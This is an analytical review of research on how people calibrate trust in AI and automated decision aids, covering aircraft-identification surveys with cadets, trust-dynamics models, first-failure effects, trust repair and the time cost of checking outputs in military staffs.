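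A reputation helps users only if it is accurate and applies to the conditions they face. In this experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be, so following the "tested" adviser more often could not improve anyone's answers. Outside the laboratory, testing usually provides some evidence of accuracy, but perhaps not in the conditions users face. If engineers had tested the tool in the earlier example only by day, they could truthfully tell Ana it was 95% accurate, and she would trust it even more at night.

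The effect of teaching people about AI may depend on how much they learn. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to follow it 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. This suggests a little familiarity makes people more willing to follow an AI, while a lot makes them more selective. But the survey compared different people and did not teach anyone, so it cannot show what a training course would do.

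Operators also need to judge their own ability accurately, because their reliance on a tool depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust in it (Lee and Moray, 1994). In the nine-country survey, participants completed five practice rounds with feedback. Those who got every round wrong later changed their answer more than 25% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

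It makes sense for more skilled people to take less advice only if their skill holds up in the conditions they face. The practice rounds had no time limit and hid no features of the aircraft, so a good score could give people too much confidence for the harder rounds. Similarly, if Ana's accuracy fell to 60% at night, she would be right to keep following a tool that was 65% accurate. Self-confidence can also be too low. Horowitz and Kahn cite work by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which people often blamed themselves for an AI's mistakes and then relied even more on an AI that performed poorly.

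### Displays of changing confidence

A tool that reported its own confidence could, in principle, spare operators much of this learning. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) argued that operators who know only a system's overall reliability cannot easily decide when to follow it. They tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Its display showed the system's current confidence and how it had changed over time. According to Taylor's summary, pilots' trust was better calibrated with this display than with information about overall reliability alone.

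Taylor describes an attempt to do something similar for the dogfighting software, using a virtual-reality cockpit. The pilot could take over from the software at any time, and the display gave an estimate such as a 75% chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. A separate assessor based this estimate on the flying software's past performance in similar situations. The estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor judged that it would be useful only if it was reliable. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display down to a speed people could follow.

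Later studies of AI tools have had mixed results. Nizri and colleagues review an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to improve their joint decisions with the AI. Improvement also depended on the person knowing something the model did not. For example, a warning that a tool is only 65% accurate at night helps an operator who can reach 75% alone, but makes no difference to one who can reach only 60%. In another study they review, adding probabilities to an AI's labels for ambiguous animal photographs brought no significant improvement and sometimes made people more sceptical.

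Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model's confidence changes what people do. In one task, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts each and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated 20 applications before and after seeing the model's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay. After each case, participants saw the outcome and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

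Calibration reduced the model's expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. Participants' trust ratings did not change significantly, and their actions followed the calibrated forecasts no more closely than the uncalibrated ones. They reported less trust in a version whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes.

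Users may have had too little evidence to notice the improvement. Even if all 20 forecasts had given the same 80% figure, the share that came true would typically have varied by about 9 points by chance, as much as the original error. The measure of behaviour was also a correlation between forecasts and actions, which shows whether people were more inclined to cancel when the forecast was higher, but not whether they cancelled too often or too rarely overall. Better-calibrated figures could have improved those decisions without changing the correlation.

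A different adjustment did change behaviour. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make choices under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues used a standard formula for the probability w(p) that people perceive when they see a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used a γ of 0.71, at which people would perceive 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. They reversed this distortion, so a calibrated 80% would be displayed as roughly 90%. In both tasks, people's actions followed the adjusted figures significantly more closely than the ordinary calibrated ones, but their trust ratings still did not change.

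In a headquarters, the adjustment would mean that the figures on the screen were no longer calibrated. An operator who told a commander that an identification was 90% certain would be passing on a number chosen for its effect on the reader. Experienced users might also learn that the tool's "90%" is right only 80% of the time and discount it, which would undo the adjustment. Following a forecast more closely improves decisions only when the forecast is accurate enough to justify it.

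Software could also advise operators when to follow a tool, instead of giving them a percentage to interpret. Henrique and Santos built an indicator that learns from past cases whose opinion to trust in which circumstances. In data from three earlier sets of experiments, its choices produced 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants' choices. However, nobody used the indicator while making decisions, and operators would also have to decide how far to trust it.

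### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had to distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After the practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could keep or change their answer.

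The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for civilians (143 of 1,592).

Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to them. The civilians in this comparison changed their answers about as often for either level of testing (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but here, as in the original survey, the adviser's level of testing was unrelated to how often it was right.

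Cadets also appeared to reject correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and infer that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the number of trials suggests a different explanation.

According to the paper's text, the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the reported trial counts are close to the expected number of trials with AI advice of any kind. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it, against 516 reported. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, against 1,592 reported. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time, however skilled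 the participants were. The analysis should therefore have contained only about 262 trials for cadets and 780 for civilians.

The counts almost certainly include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

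The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how often cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer. The advice would have been correct in about half of their 516 trials, or 258. Cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these and switched in about 29. If their first answers were right as often as in practice (77%), the AI would have agreed with them in about 199 trials and contradicted them in 59. They would then have rejected correct advice in about 30 of those 59 trials, or roughly half. If time pressure had reduced their accuracy to 60%, they would have rejected it in about 74 of 103 trials, or 72%.

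So the 44% does not measure how often people reject correct advice that they disagree with, and the true rate could well be higher. Such rejections would make up only about 6% to 14% of all the cadets' trials with AI advice. The paper reports more than 11 times as many cases of aversion as of automation bias among cadets, but this estimate suggests a ratio between 1.5 and 4. The similar percentages also do not show that cadets and civilians were equally averse. The cadets scored much higher in practice (77% against 52%), so more of their unchanged answers were probably correct answers that the AI had confirmed.

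The finding about wrong advice is better supported. A separate regression in the paper, limited to trials with wrong AI advice, estimates that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These rates are about double the headline figures, but the gap between the groups remains. The rates include trials in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. Removing those trials would probably widen the gap, because the cadets seem to have made fewer mistakes of their own.

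On the same rough assumptions, when the AI disagreed with the cadets, they switched 28% to 49% of the time if it was right, but only 10% to 13% of the time if it was wrong. This suggests that they looked at the picture again and calibrated their trust case by case, rather than stubbornly keeping their first answers. The overall switching rates are uncertain, however, because the paper's tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%.

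It is also unclear why the groups differed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the regression neither background in AI nor general trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice.

The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter much because the aircraft task had not changed and most people still knew little about AI. The unchanged task makes the groups' skill comparable, but people may have become more or less willing to believe an AI since 2022. The civilians also came from nine countries, and far fewer of them were men. American students surveyed in the same year as the cadets would have been a much better comparison.

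### Plans and forecasts of intent

All of these experiments used questions with a known right answer, such as whether an aircraft was hostile or whether a borrower repaid a loan. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, objects that many of the outputs commanders now receive, such as proposed courses of action, have no right answer that anyone can check in advance. Trust then depends largely on whether the output agrees with the staff's experience, which may reinforce their biases.

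In his shorter commentary, Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Puzzles have a right answer, which more data can help people find. Mysteries, such as what an enemy will decide to do, have no objectively correct solution. If a problem has no correct solution, a tool has no accuracy rate on it for an operator's trust to match.

Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibrating trust requires someone who can judge whether an output is correct, as well as goals and options that are already settled. They imagine a hiker who asks a tool to choose between two paths as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was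 right to trust the tool about distance but may have asked it the wrong question. Similarly, a tool could give a staff an excellent plan for capturing a bridge even though the staff had no good reason to capture it.

Calibration is measured over sets of forecasts, such as all those that a tool marks 80%, so it doesn't require judging any single forecast right or wrong. It does require events that somebody can later observe. Staffs can therefore ask for forecasts such as "an armoured battalion will cross the river within 72 hours" instead of "the enemy intends to retake the town", which is too vague to check.

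Staff can test much of a plan in the same way. A course of action depends on claims about road speeds, fuel consumption, bridge strength and enemy positions, many of which they can check before or after the operation. Over time, an operator might learn that a planning tool is dependable on fuel but overestimates road speeds. Her trust would then be specific in Lee and See's sense, even though she could not say how often the tool's plans were "right".

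Pfaff's alternative needs this sort of feedback too. He proposes judging how well the people and software together fit their environment, including whether they produce plausible explanations and adapt when events prove them wrong. Commanders would assess this over repeated decisions and watch for signs that the system's understanding was drifting from the situation. To notice that drift, they would have to compare what the system led them to expect with what happened. He is right that the staff's performance matters as well as the model's, but this means commanders should calibrate their trust in the two together, not that calibration is impossible.

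Having too few cases is a more serious problem. Suppose that only 13 of a tool's first 20 forecasts marked 80% come true, or 65%. A perfectly calibrated tool would do that badly or worse about 9% of the time by chance. A staff may not see 20 comparable river crossings in a whole campaign, and the enemy may change tactics before it does. Even a long and accurate record would not show whether the chosen plan was better than the ones the commander rejected, since nobody carried those out.

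## Why a few wrong results lower trust so much

Staff who have seen only a few of a tool's forecasts have little evidence to judge it by, and they rarely give right and wrong forecasts equal weight. In most experiments, one wrong output lowers trust by more than one right output raises it, and it takes many right outputs to restore that trust. Part of the difference arises because trust that is already high has more room to fall than to rise. To show that people are biased against a tool, researchers have to show that an error lowers trust by more than the tool's record justifies.

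### Trust measured after every output

In an early experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control its pumps and heater by hand or leave them to the automation. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and fell sharply on the two trials when a pump failed. Manzey and colleagues (2012) found a similar fall in trust when an aid failed once or twice among 20 successes. With so few failures, it was unclear whether people were reacting to the errors or to their rarity.

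In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested whether the pattern holds when errors are common. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then 40 pairs that each contained one of those pictures and one new one. For each pair, participants chose the picture they thought they had seen before, saw an automated aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

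| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When participants' own answers were the same, a wrong recommendation changed trust about three times as much as a right one (3.7 against 1.2, and 4.2 against 1.6), even though some participants saw the aid fail 12 times in 40 trials.

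An error lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong (5.0 points against 3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because participants judged the aid partly by a result the aid did not fully determine. However, the 5.0-point drop occurred when participants had given up a correct answer to follow the aid, and the 3.7-point drop when they had ignored it. The error did harm only in the first case, so some difference in reaction seems reasonable.

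Correct recommendations also raised trust more when the participant had been wrong (1.9 points) than when the participant had already been right (1.2 points). A skilled operator will therefore see less reason to value a tool, since most of its correct outputs match what she already knew.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave people an aid that identified faults in a system they were supervising, and varied how long they used the aid before it failed. Failures affected both people's trust in the aid and how uncritically they relied on it more than correct recommendations did. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), a study of automated driving, found that trust fell drastically once people saw that the automation was imperfect, then returned gradually while it worked well.

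### A model of gains and losses

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe these changes with a simple formula. Each person has a running score for the tool's successes, a, and another for its failures, b:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Every success adds a fixed amount to a, and every failure adds a fixed amount to b. The starting values represent the person's attitude before using the tool. (In the full model, trust at any moment is a probability distribution, and the formula gives its average.)

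Suppose trust is a/(a + b) and an operator starts with a = b = 1, which gives a trust of 0.5. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b. After nine successes, a is 10 and trust is 10/11, or 0.91. One failure then raises b to 4, and trust falls to 10/14, or 0.71. To return to 0.91, the operator needs 30 more successes, which raise a to 40 and trust to 40/44.

Much of that loss would occur even if she weighed successes and failures equally. If a failure added only 1 to b, her trust would fall from 10/11 (0.91) to 10/12 (0.83), and she would need ten successes to restore it. Another success instead would have raised her trust by less than one percentage point, a tenth of the drop from the failure. The three-to-one ratio of drop to rise in the picture experiment is therefore not proof of bias. For someone who weighs successes and failures equally, the expected ratio is about two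 to one when the tool is right 70% of the time, four to one at 80% and nine to one at 90%.

A better sign of bias is where trust eventually settles. If the tool is right a share r of the time, the formula gives:

long-run trust = (r × success weight) ÷ [(r × success weight) + ((1 − r) × failure weight)]

| | Failure weight 1 | Failure weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after nine successes | 0.91 | 0.91 |
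| Trust after one failure | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Successes needed to recover | 10 | 30 |
| Long-run trust in a tool that is right 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.75 |

An operator who weighs failures three times as heavily as successes will always underrate the tool, however long she uses it.

The picture experiment suggests a milder bias. After the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If participants were rating how accurate they thought the aid was, and their ratings had stopped changing, these averages would imply that they weighed a failure between 1.4 and 2 times as heavily as a success. But a rating of 57 on a scale from no trust to complete trust need not mean that the person expects the aid to be right 57% of the time, and 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle.

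Guo and Yang fitted their model to ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. A detection aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time alerted them when it found a threat. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and the failure weight was generally larger than the success weight. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's earlier model. That is a good fit, but the model used each person's first ten ratings and was updated with a new one every ten trials. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

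The model worked much better for some people than for others. Most participants' trust followed the aid's record and then settled. The trust of a group Guo and Yang call "oscillators" swung up and down, while "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. A few wrong results cannot explain the disbelievers' low trust, which may persist even after a long run of correct results.

In the model, the tool's accuracy also stays constant and the user immediately learns whether each output was right. Neither assumption is safe in military operations, where suppliers update software and the enemy changes tactics.

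### An aid that improved without regaining trust

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, studied how trust changes as an automated aid becomes more or less accurate. Their 98 participants judged whether patterns of small squares contained more blue or more orange. The aid gave its answer before each pattern appeared for 1.2 seconds. The task was hard because the colours were always in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants completed six blocks of 50 trials and rated their trust every ten trials. For 53 people, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% in the first block to 100% in the last, in steps of ten percentage points. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%.

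Trust fell in both groups. People whose aid got worse kept trusting it for a while before their ratings dropped. Among those whose aid got better, trust declined steadily, even after the aid had stopped making mistakes, according to *Most people don't trust automation*, the team's account for general readers. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid whose accuracy started at 70% and reached 100% in the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

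Guo and Yang's formula cannot produce the first of these results. Fifty successes with no failures would have to raise trust, whatever the weights.

The likely reason is that participants never found out whether the aid was right. They could judge it only by whether it agreed with their own impression of an almost evenly split pattern, so anyone who often misjudged such patterns would often disagree even with a perfect aid. In the second experiment, participants were right only 80% to 85% of the time even when the aid made no errors, so they must have rejected correct advice in the other 15% to 20% of those trials. Many participants probably counted these disagreements as the aid's mistakes.

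So the study does not show that people ignore an improvement they can see. But operators who seldom learn whether a tool was right are in a similar position to the study's participants. If the tool starts badly, they may have no way to discover that it has improved.

The group whose aid improved also had good reason to distrust it at first, because an aid that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than a coin toss. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid less than about 70% to 75% accurate can leave people worse off than having none. The group still gave more correct answers as the aid improved, so they must have followed it on at least some trials, even as they reported less and less trust in it.

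### The expectation that machines are perfect

Many researchers attribute the steep fall in trust to people's expectations of machines. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its opinion. The students considered it trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Psychologists call the belief that machines don't make mistakes a "perfect automation schema". People who hold this belief have to abandon it after the first error, whereas most people already expect a colleague to make occasional mistakes.

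*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants chose whether to tie their bonus to the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human, often themselves. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. No forecaster could be exactly right every time on these tasks, so anyone who watched the model saw it err. Participants also lost confidence faster in the model than in a human who made the same mistake.

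Trust may fall sharply because operators believe that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all, rather than because they have high expectations of it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures this all-or-none belief separately from high expectations. Only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after errors. An operator can therefore expect a great deal from a tool and still lose little trust after a mistake, provided that she doesn't see it as proof that the tool is broken.

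Other evidence suggests that people are no less tolerant of errors from machines than from humans. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people assessed simulated X-rays with help from what they believed was an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Trust fell and recovered in the same way for all three. This result is hard to reconcile completely with the bonus studies. One difference is that Dietvorst's participants had to choose between two forecasters, while Rieger's made the final decision themselves and could accept or reject the advice each time.

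### Errors that stand out in memory

A simpler explanation requires no beliefs about machines at all. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, argue that ordinary learning and memory are enough. In their computer model of a user, each experience with a tool leaves a memory of the situation, the choice and the outcome. To decide whether to rely on the tool again, the model blends the outcomes of similar past cases, and gives more weight to memories that are stronger:

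strength of a memory = log(sum of t^(−d) over every time the event occurred) + random noise

Here t is the time since each occurrence, and d determines how fast memories fade. When d is 0.5, an event one trial ago contributes 1 to the sum, while one 25 trials ago contributes 0.2. A recent error therefore has a strong influence, which fades if no others follow. In Guo and Yang's formula, by contrast, a failure stays in b permanently, and only new successes can reduce its effect.

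Fading memory explains why recent errors affect trust more than old ones, but it also makes recent successes matter more than old ones. For errors to affect trust more than successes do, they must also be easier to notice or remember. This is plausible in an operations room. An operator moves on after the tool labels a track correctly, but if it labels an airliner as a bomber, she has to stop, correct the label and perhaps explain the mistake to her commander.

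### Failures on easy cases

People also seem to take some errors as stronger evidence than others that an aid is unreliable. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) had people search for targets with an aid that made mistakes either only on difficult trials or on trials that people found easy. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they most needed help, and their performance suffered.

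This inference would be sensible for a human assistant, because a person who misses a tank in an open field is unlikely to find one under a camouflage net. It is less reliable for a machine, which may use quite different features of the image. An image-recognition model could miss the tank in the field because of a strong shadow across it, but still detect the hidden one from a pattern that people would overlook. Without other information about how the tool works, the operator can only assume that its difficulties resemble her own.

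Language models may make this problem worse. The aids in these experiments gave one of two answers, whereas a draft plan from a language model contains many separate claims. If the draft puts a well-known town on the wrong side of a river, a staff officer may also distrust its fuel calculations, though the mistake may have little bearing on them. But a plausible false statement that nobody notices won't lower trust. Trust in a language model may therefore depend more on which of its errors the staff can recognise than on how many it makes.

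### Rational inference from one error

A sharp fall in trust can also be rational. Suppose an operator knows that her new tool is either a good version, which is wrong 1% of the time, or a poor one, which is wrong 20% of the time, and that the two are equally likely. An error is 20 times as likely to come from the poor version, so a single error raises the probability that she has the poor version from 50% to about 95%.

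She learns much less from a success, because both versions are usually right. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the good version by only 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24. An error divides those odds by 20, so she needs about 14 successes to cancel it (1.24¹⁴ ≈ 20).

In this example, an error affects the operator's trust more than a success does because errors are rarer and more informative about which version she has. This happens even though she has no bias against machines and forgets nothing. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much the two possible versions differ. If one were right 90% of the time and the other 80%, an error would only double the odds that she had the poorer one, and about six successes would cancel it.

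Trust also falls less after an error if the operator has already seen many correct results. After about 22 successes, the odds are 99 to 1 that she has the good version. One error then raises the probability that she has the poor version to only about 17%, compared with 95% if the error had been the first result she saw.

Rational inference can't explain all of the experimental results. An operator who reasoned this way would eventually reach the right level of trust, as would Guo and Yang's fair averager, but many people don't. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which users underestimated the accuracy of imperfect aids. Rational inference also can't explain why people would lose confidence faster in a model than in a human after the same mistake, unless they had reason to think that the model's mistakes were a better predictor of its future performance.

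The right remedy also depends on the explanation. If users expect perfection, somebody should tell them that the tool makes mistakes. If they overlook its successes, showing them its full record might help. And if they are drawing a reasonable conclusion from limited evidence, they need more evidence, and reassurance from the supplier shouldn't persuade them.

### First failures and recovery

Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, reviewed experiments with imperfect automation and distinguished the harm done by its first failure from the harm done by later ones. The idea that the first failure is especially harmful became known as the first-failure effect. This makes sense for performance, because an operator whose tool has never failed may have stopped watching it and be slow to take over. It is much less clear whether the first failure is also especially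 harmful to trust.

A larger drop in trust after the first failure would not prove that operators give that failure more weight than later ones. In the example with a failure weight of 3, the first failure lowered trust by 0.20, from 0.91 to 0.71. A second failure straight afterwards would lower it by only 0.13, to 0.59, even though the formula gives both failures the same weight. The second drop is smaller because there is less trust left to lose and a longer record to outweigh.

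*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) compared early and late failures. In a simulator, 40 drivers sat in a self-driving car on a motorway and were free to watch videos on a tablet. The first two drives had no serious faults. In the third, the car twice swerved strongly towards the neighbouring lane, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened near the beginning of the drive for half the drivers and late in the drive for the other half. The drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 at eight points in each drive.

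Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, which was not a statistically significant difference. But with 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in either direction. The drivers had also spent half an hour with automated driving beforehand, so they were not complete beginners even when the failure came early. However, Ebinger and colleagues told them that each drive used a different version of the system.

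Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more. Ebinger and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how researchers measured trust. One study asked people about their trust only after they had finished, when a late failure was still fresh in their minds, and found late failures more damaging. Another added up ratings given during the task and found early failures more damaging. People in that study who saw a late failure had little time left to give low ratings.

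Ten seconds after the second early swerve, drivers in the simulator trusted the car more than at the previous rating, and their trust fully recovered before the end of the 15-minute drive. The second swerve did little harm to trust, which may suggest a first-failure effect after all, but the drivers may simply have learned what a swerve involved. They watched the road more when the car failed but soon went back to their videos. Kraus et al. also found that malfunctions lowered trust in automated driving only temporarily.

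The drivers' quick return to full trust was not clearly justified. Nobody had repaired the fault or told them why the car swerved, and it had swerved twice in a few minutes. Someone judging the car fairly on that record would probably have stayed wary for longer. The drivers may therefore have trusted the car too much, whereas most writers on algorithm aversion worry that people trust algorithms too little.

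### People who prefer an algorithm's advice

People do not always start out sceptical of algorithms. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people generally relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph and predicting how popular a song would become. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

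These results conflict less with the bonus studies than the two titles suggest. Logg's participants generally had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, whereas in Dietvorst's studies, seeing the model perform made people less willing to use it. A user could consistently prefer an algorithm's advice at first and reject it after a week of poor results.

In one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. They had not seen the algorithm fail, so their reluctance probably came from confidence in their own judgement.

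People who lose trust after an error often keep using the tool. Participants in the colour experiment kept using it while their ratings fell, and in one study reviewed by Fike and colleagues, seeing a tool's errors reduced people's reliance on it less than their stated trust. A few wrong results can therefore greatly lower an operator's stated trust but reduce her reliance on the tool much less.

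### Repairing trust and repairing calibration

Explaining the cause of an error is the most promising way to win trust back, but it can create too much trust. In the studies with camouflaged soldiers, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. An explanation can make an error seem understandable, and therefore less alarming, without making the next error less likely.

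The explanation improves calibration if it helps the operator judge when to trust the tool. In the earlier example, Ana's tool is more accurate than she is by day but less accurate at night. After it makes a bad mistake one night, she stops using it altogether, and her overall accuracy drops from 80% to 75%. If an engineer tells her, truthfully, that all such tools make occasional mistakes, she may start following it at all hours again and return to 80%. If the engineer tells her, also truthfully, that it performs poorly in the dark, she can follow it only by day and reach 85%.

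In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, explained itself, promised to do better or denied the mistake. After several mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness, and denials worked worst. Admitting fault can at most correct an operator's overreaction. It can also alert her to an error she would otherwise have missed, which is useful but would usually lower her trust.

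Fixing the fault gives people a reason to trust a tool again, provided they can see that the fix worked. The participants in the colour experiment never learned that their aid had improved. The old version's failures and successes are weak evidence of how the repaired one will perform, so an operator who keeps her old opinion of the tool, good or bad, is relying on an outdated record.

A unit could demonstrate the fix by running the new version on the case that went wrong and on similar cases with known answers. Testing only the original case would show little, because engineers can often correct one output without fixing the underlying problem. The operators should also see the new version run on some cases that the old version got right, since an update may introduce new errors.

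Warning people about a tool's limits before they use it may work better than any later attempt to repair trust. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers different descriptions of a cruise control system that adjusts to the car in front. Drivers who weren't told about the system's limits steadily lost trust as they encountered them, while drivers who were told beforehand did not. Rational inference predicts this difference, because an operator who expects 99% accuracy learns much more from a single error than somebody who was told to expect 90%.

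A warning about the tool's errors has to be accurate and specific. If every screen says that the tool may make mistakes, operators have no reason to doubt one output more than another, and they will probably stop reading the notice. Understating the tool's accuracy so that its errors don't disappoint operators would cause the same disuse that the warning was supposed to prevent.

Trainers have to measure how often operators accept right and wrong outputs separately to find out whether an attempt to repair trust has restored calibration or only confidence. Suppose that after a serious error an operator accepts 60% of the tool's right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. If she accepts 90% and 60% after a briefing, she is more willing to follow the tool but no better at judging when she should. If she accepts 90% and 20%, the briefing has taught her something about where the tool fails.

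## Whether low trust slows decisions

Briefing operators and demonstrating repaired software take time that busy units have little of, and the usual justification is that trust speeds up decisions. Drawing on Lee and See, Thompson (2021) argues in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* that users who don't trust an AI tool will either monitor it so closely that they lose its speed advantage or stop using it. Thompson, a US Marine captain, wanted to use this effect against an enemy. If trust makes a staff faster, undermining that trust should slow the staff down even though its software still works.

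The part of the argument about monitoring depends on four claims:

1. Operators who distrust a tool check more of its outputs.
2. Checking takes time.
3. That time delays the order.
4. Nothing gained by checking makes up for the delay.

If low trust leads operators to check a tool's output more, and checking takes time, then low trust slows decisions. It makes them worse only if the checks gain too little to justify the delay. Only the claim that checking takes time is beyond dispute, and how much that matters depends largely on how long the checks take.

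### How checking adds to decision time

For a tool that gives one output per problem, the average decision time is:

decision time = tool time + v × (c + r × u)

Here v is the share of outputs the operator checks, c is the time each check takes, r is the chance that she has to start over after a check, and u is the time the job takes without the tool.

Suppose a tool drafts a plan in 1 minute and an operator takes 4 minutes to check it. One check in five leads her to reject the plan and write her own, which takes 20 minutes. If she checks every plan, she averages 1 + 4 + (0.2 × 20), or 9 minutes. If she checks half of them, she averages 5 minutes. Low trust would make her check a larger share of plans. It might also make each check take longer, because she is more thorough, or raise the share of checked plans she rejects, because she rejects sound ones.

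An operator who checks everything is therefore much slower than one who checks nothing, but she still finishes in less than half the time she would need alone. Her distrust cancels the tool's time savings only if a check takes longer than (1 − r) × u minus the tool time, which is 15 minutes in this example. A check could easily take that long if she can check an output only by redoing the work, as with an intelligence estimate that comes without its sources, but it is unlikely to if she can compare a label with a second sensor.

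The formula also counts every minute of checking as a delay to the order, which is often wrong. In a 72-hour air planning cycle, a ten-minute check on the first day delays nothing if the staff has slack before its next deadline, and two officers can check different plans at once. In an air defence cabin, there may be nobody to spare, and every second of checking delays the order to fire. The formula also omits the time lost to wrong outputs that nobody checks, so it underestimates how long decisions take when operators trust the tool.

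### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared crews with and without AI tools in two-week trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). For DASH-2, in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software to help air battle managers choose a weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software produced 10 courses of action in roughly eight seconds. The crews took about 16 minutes to produce three.

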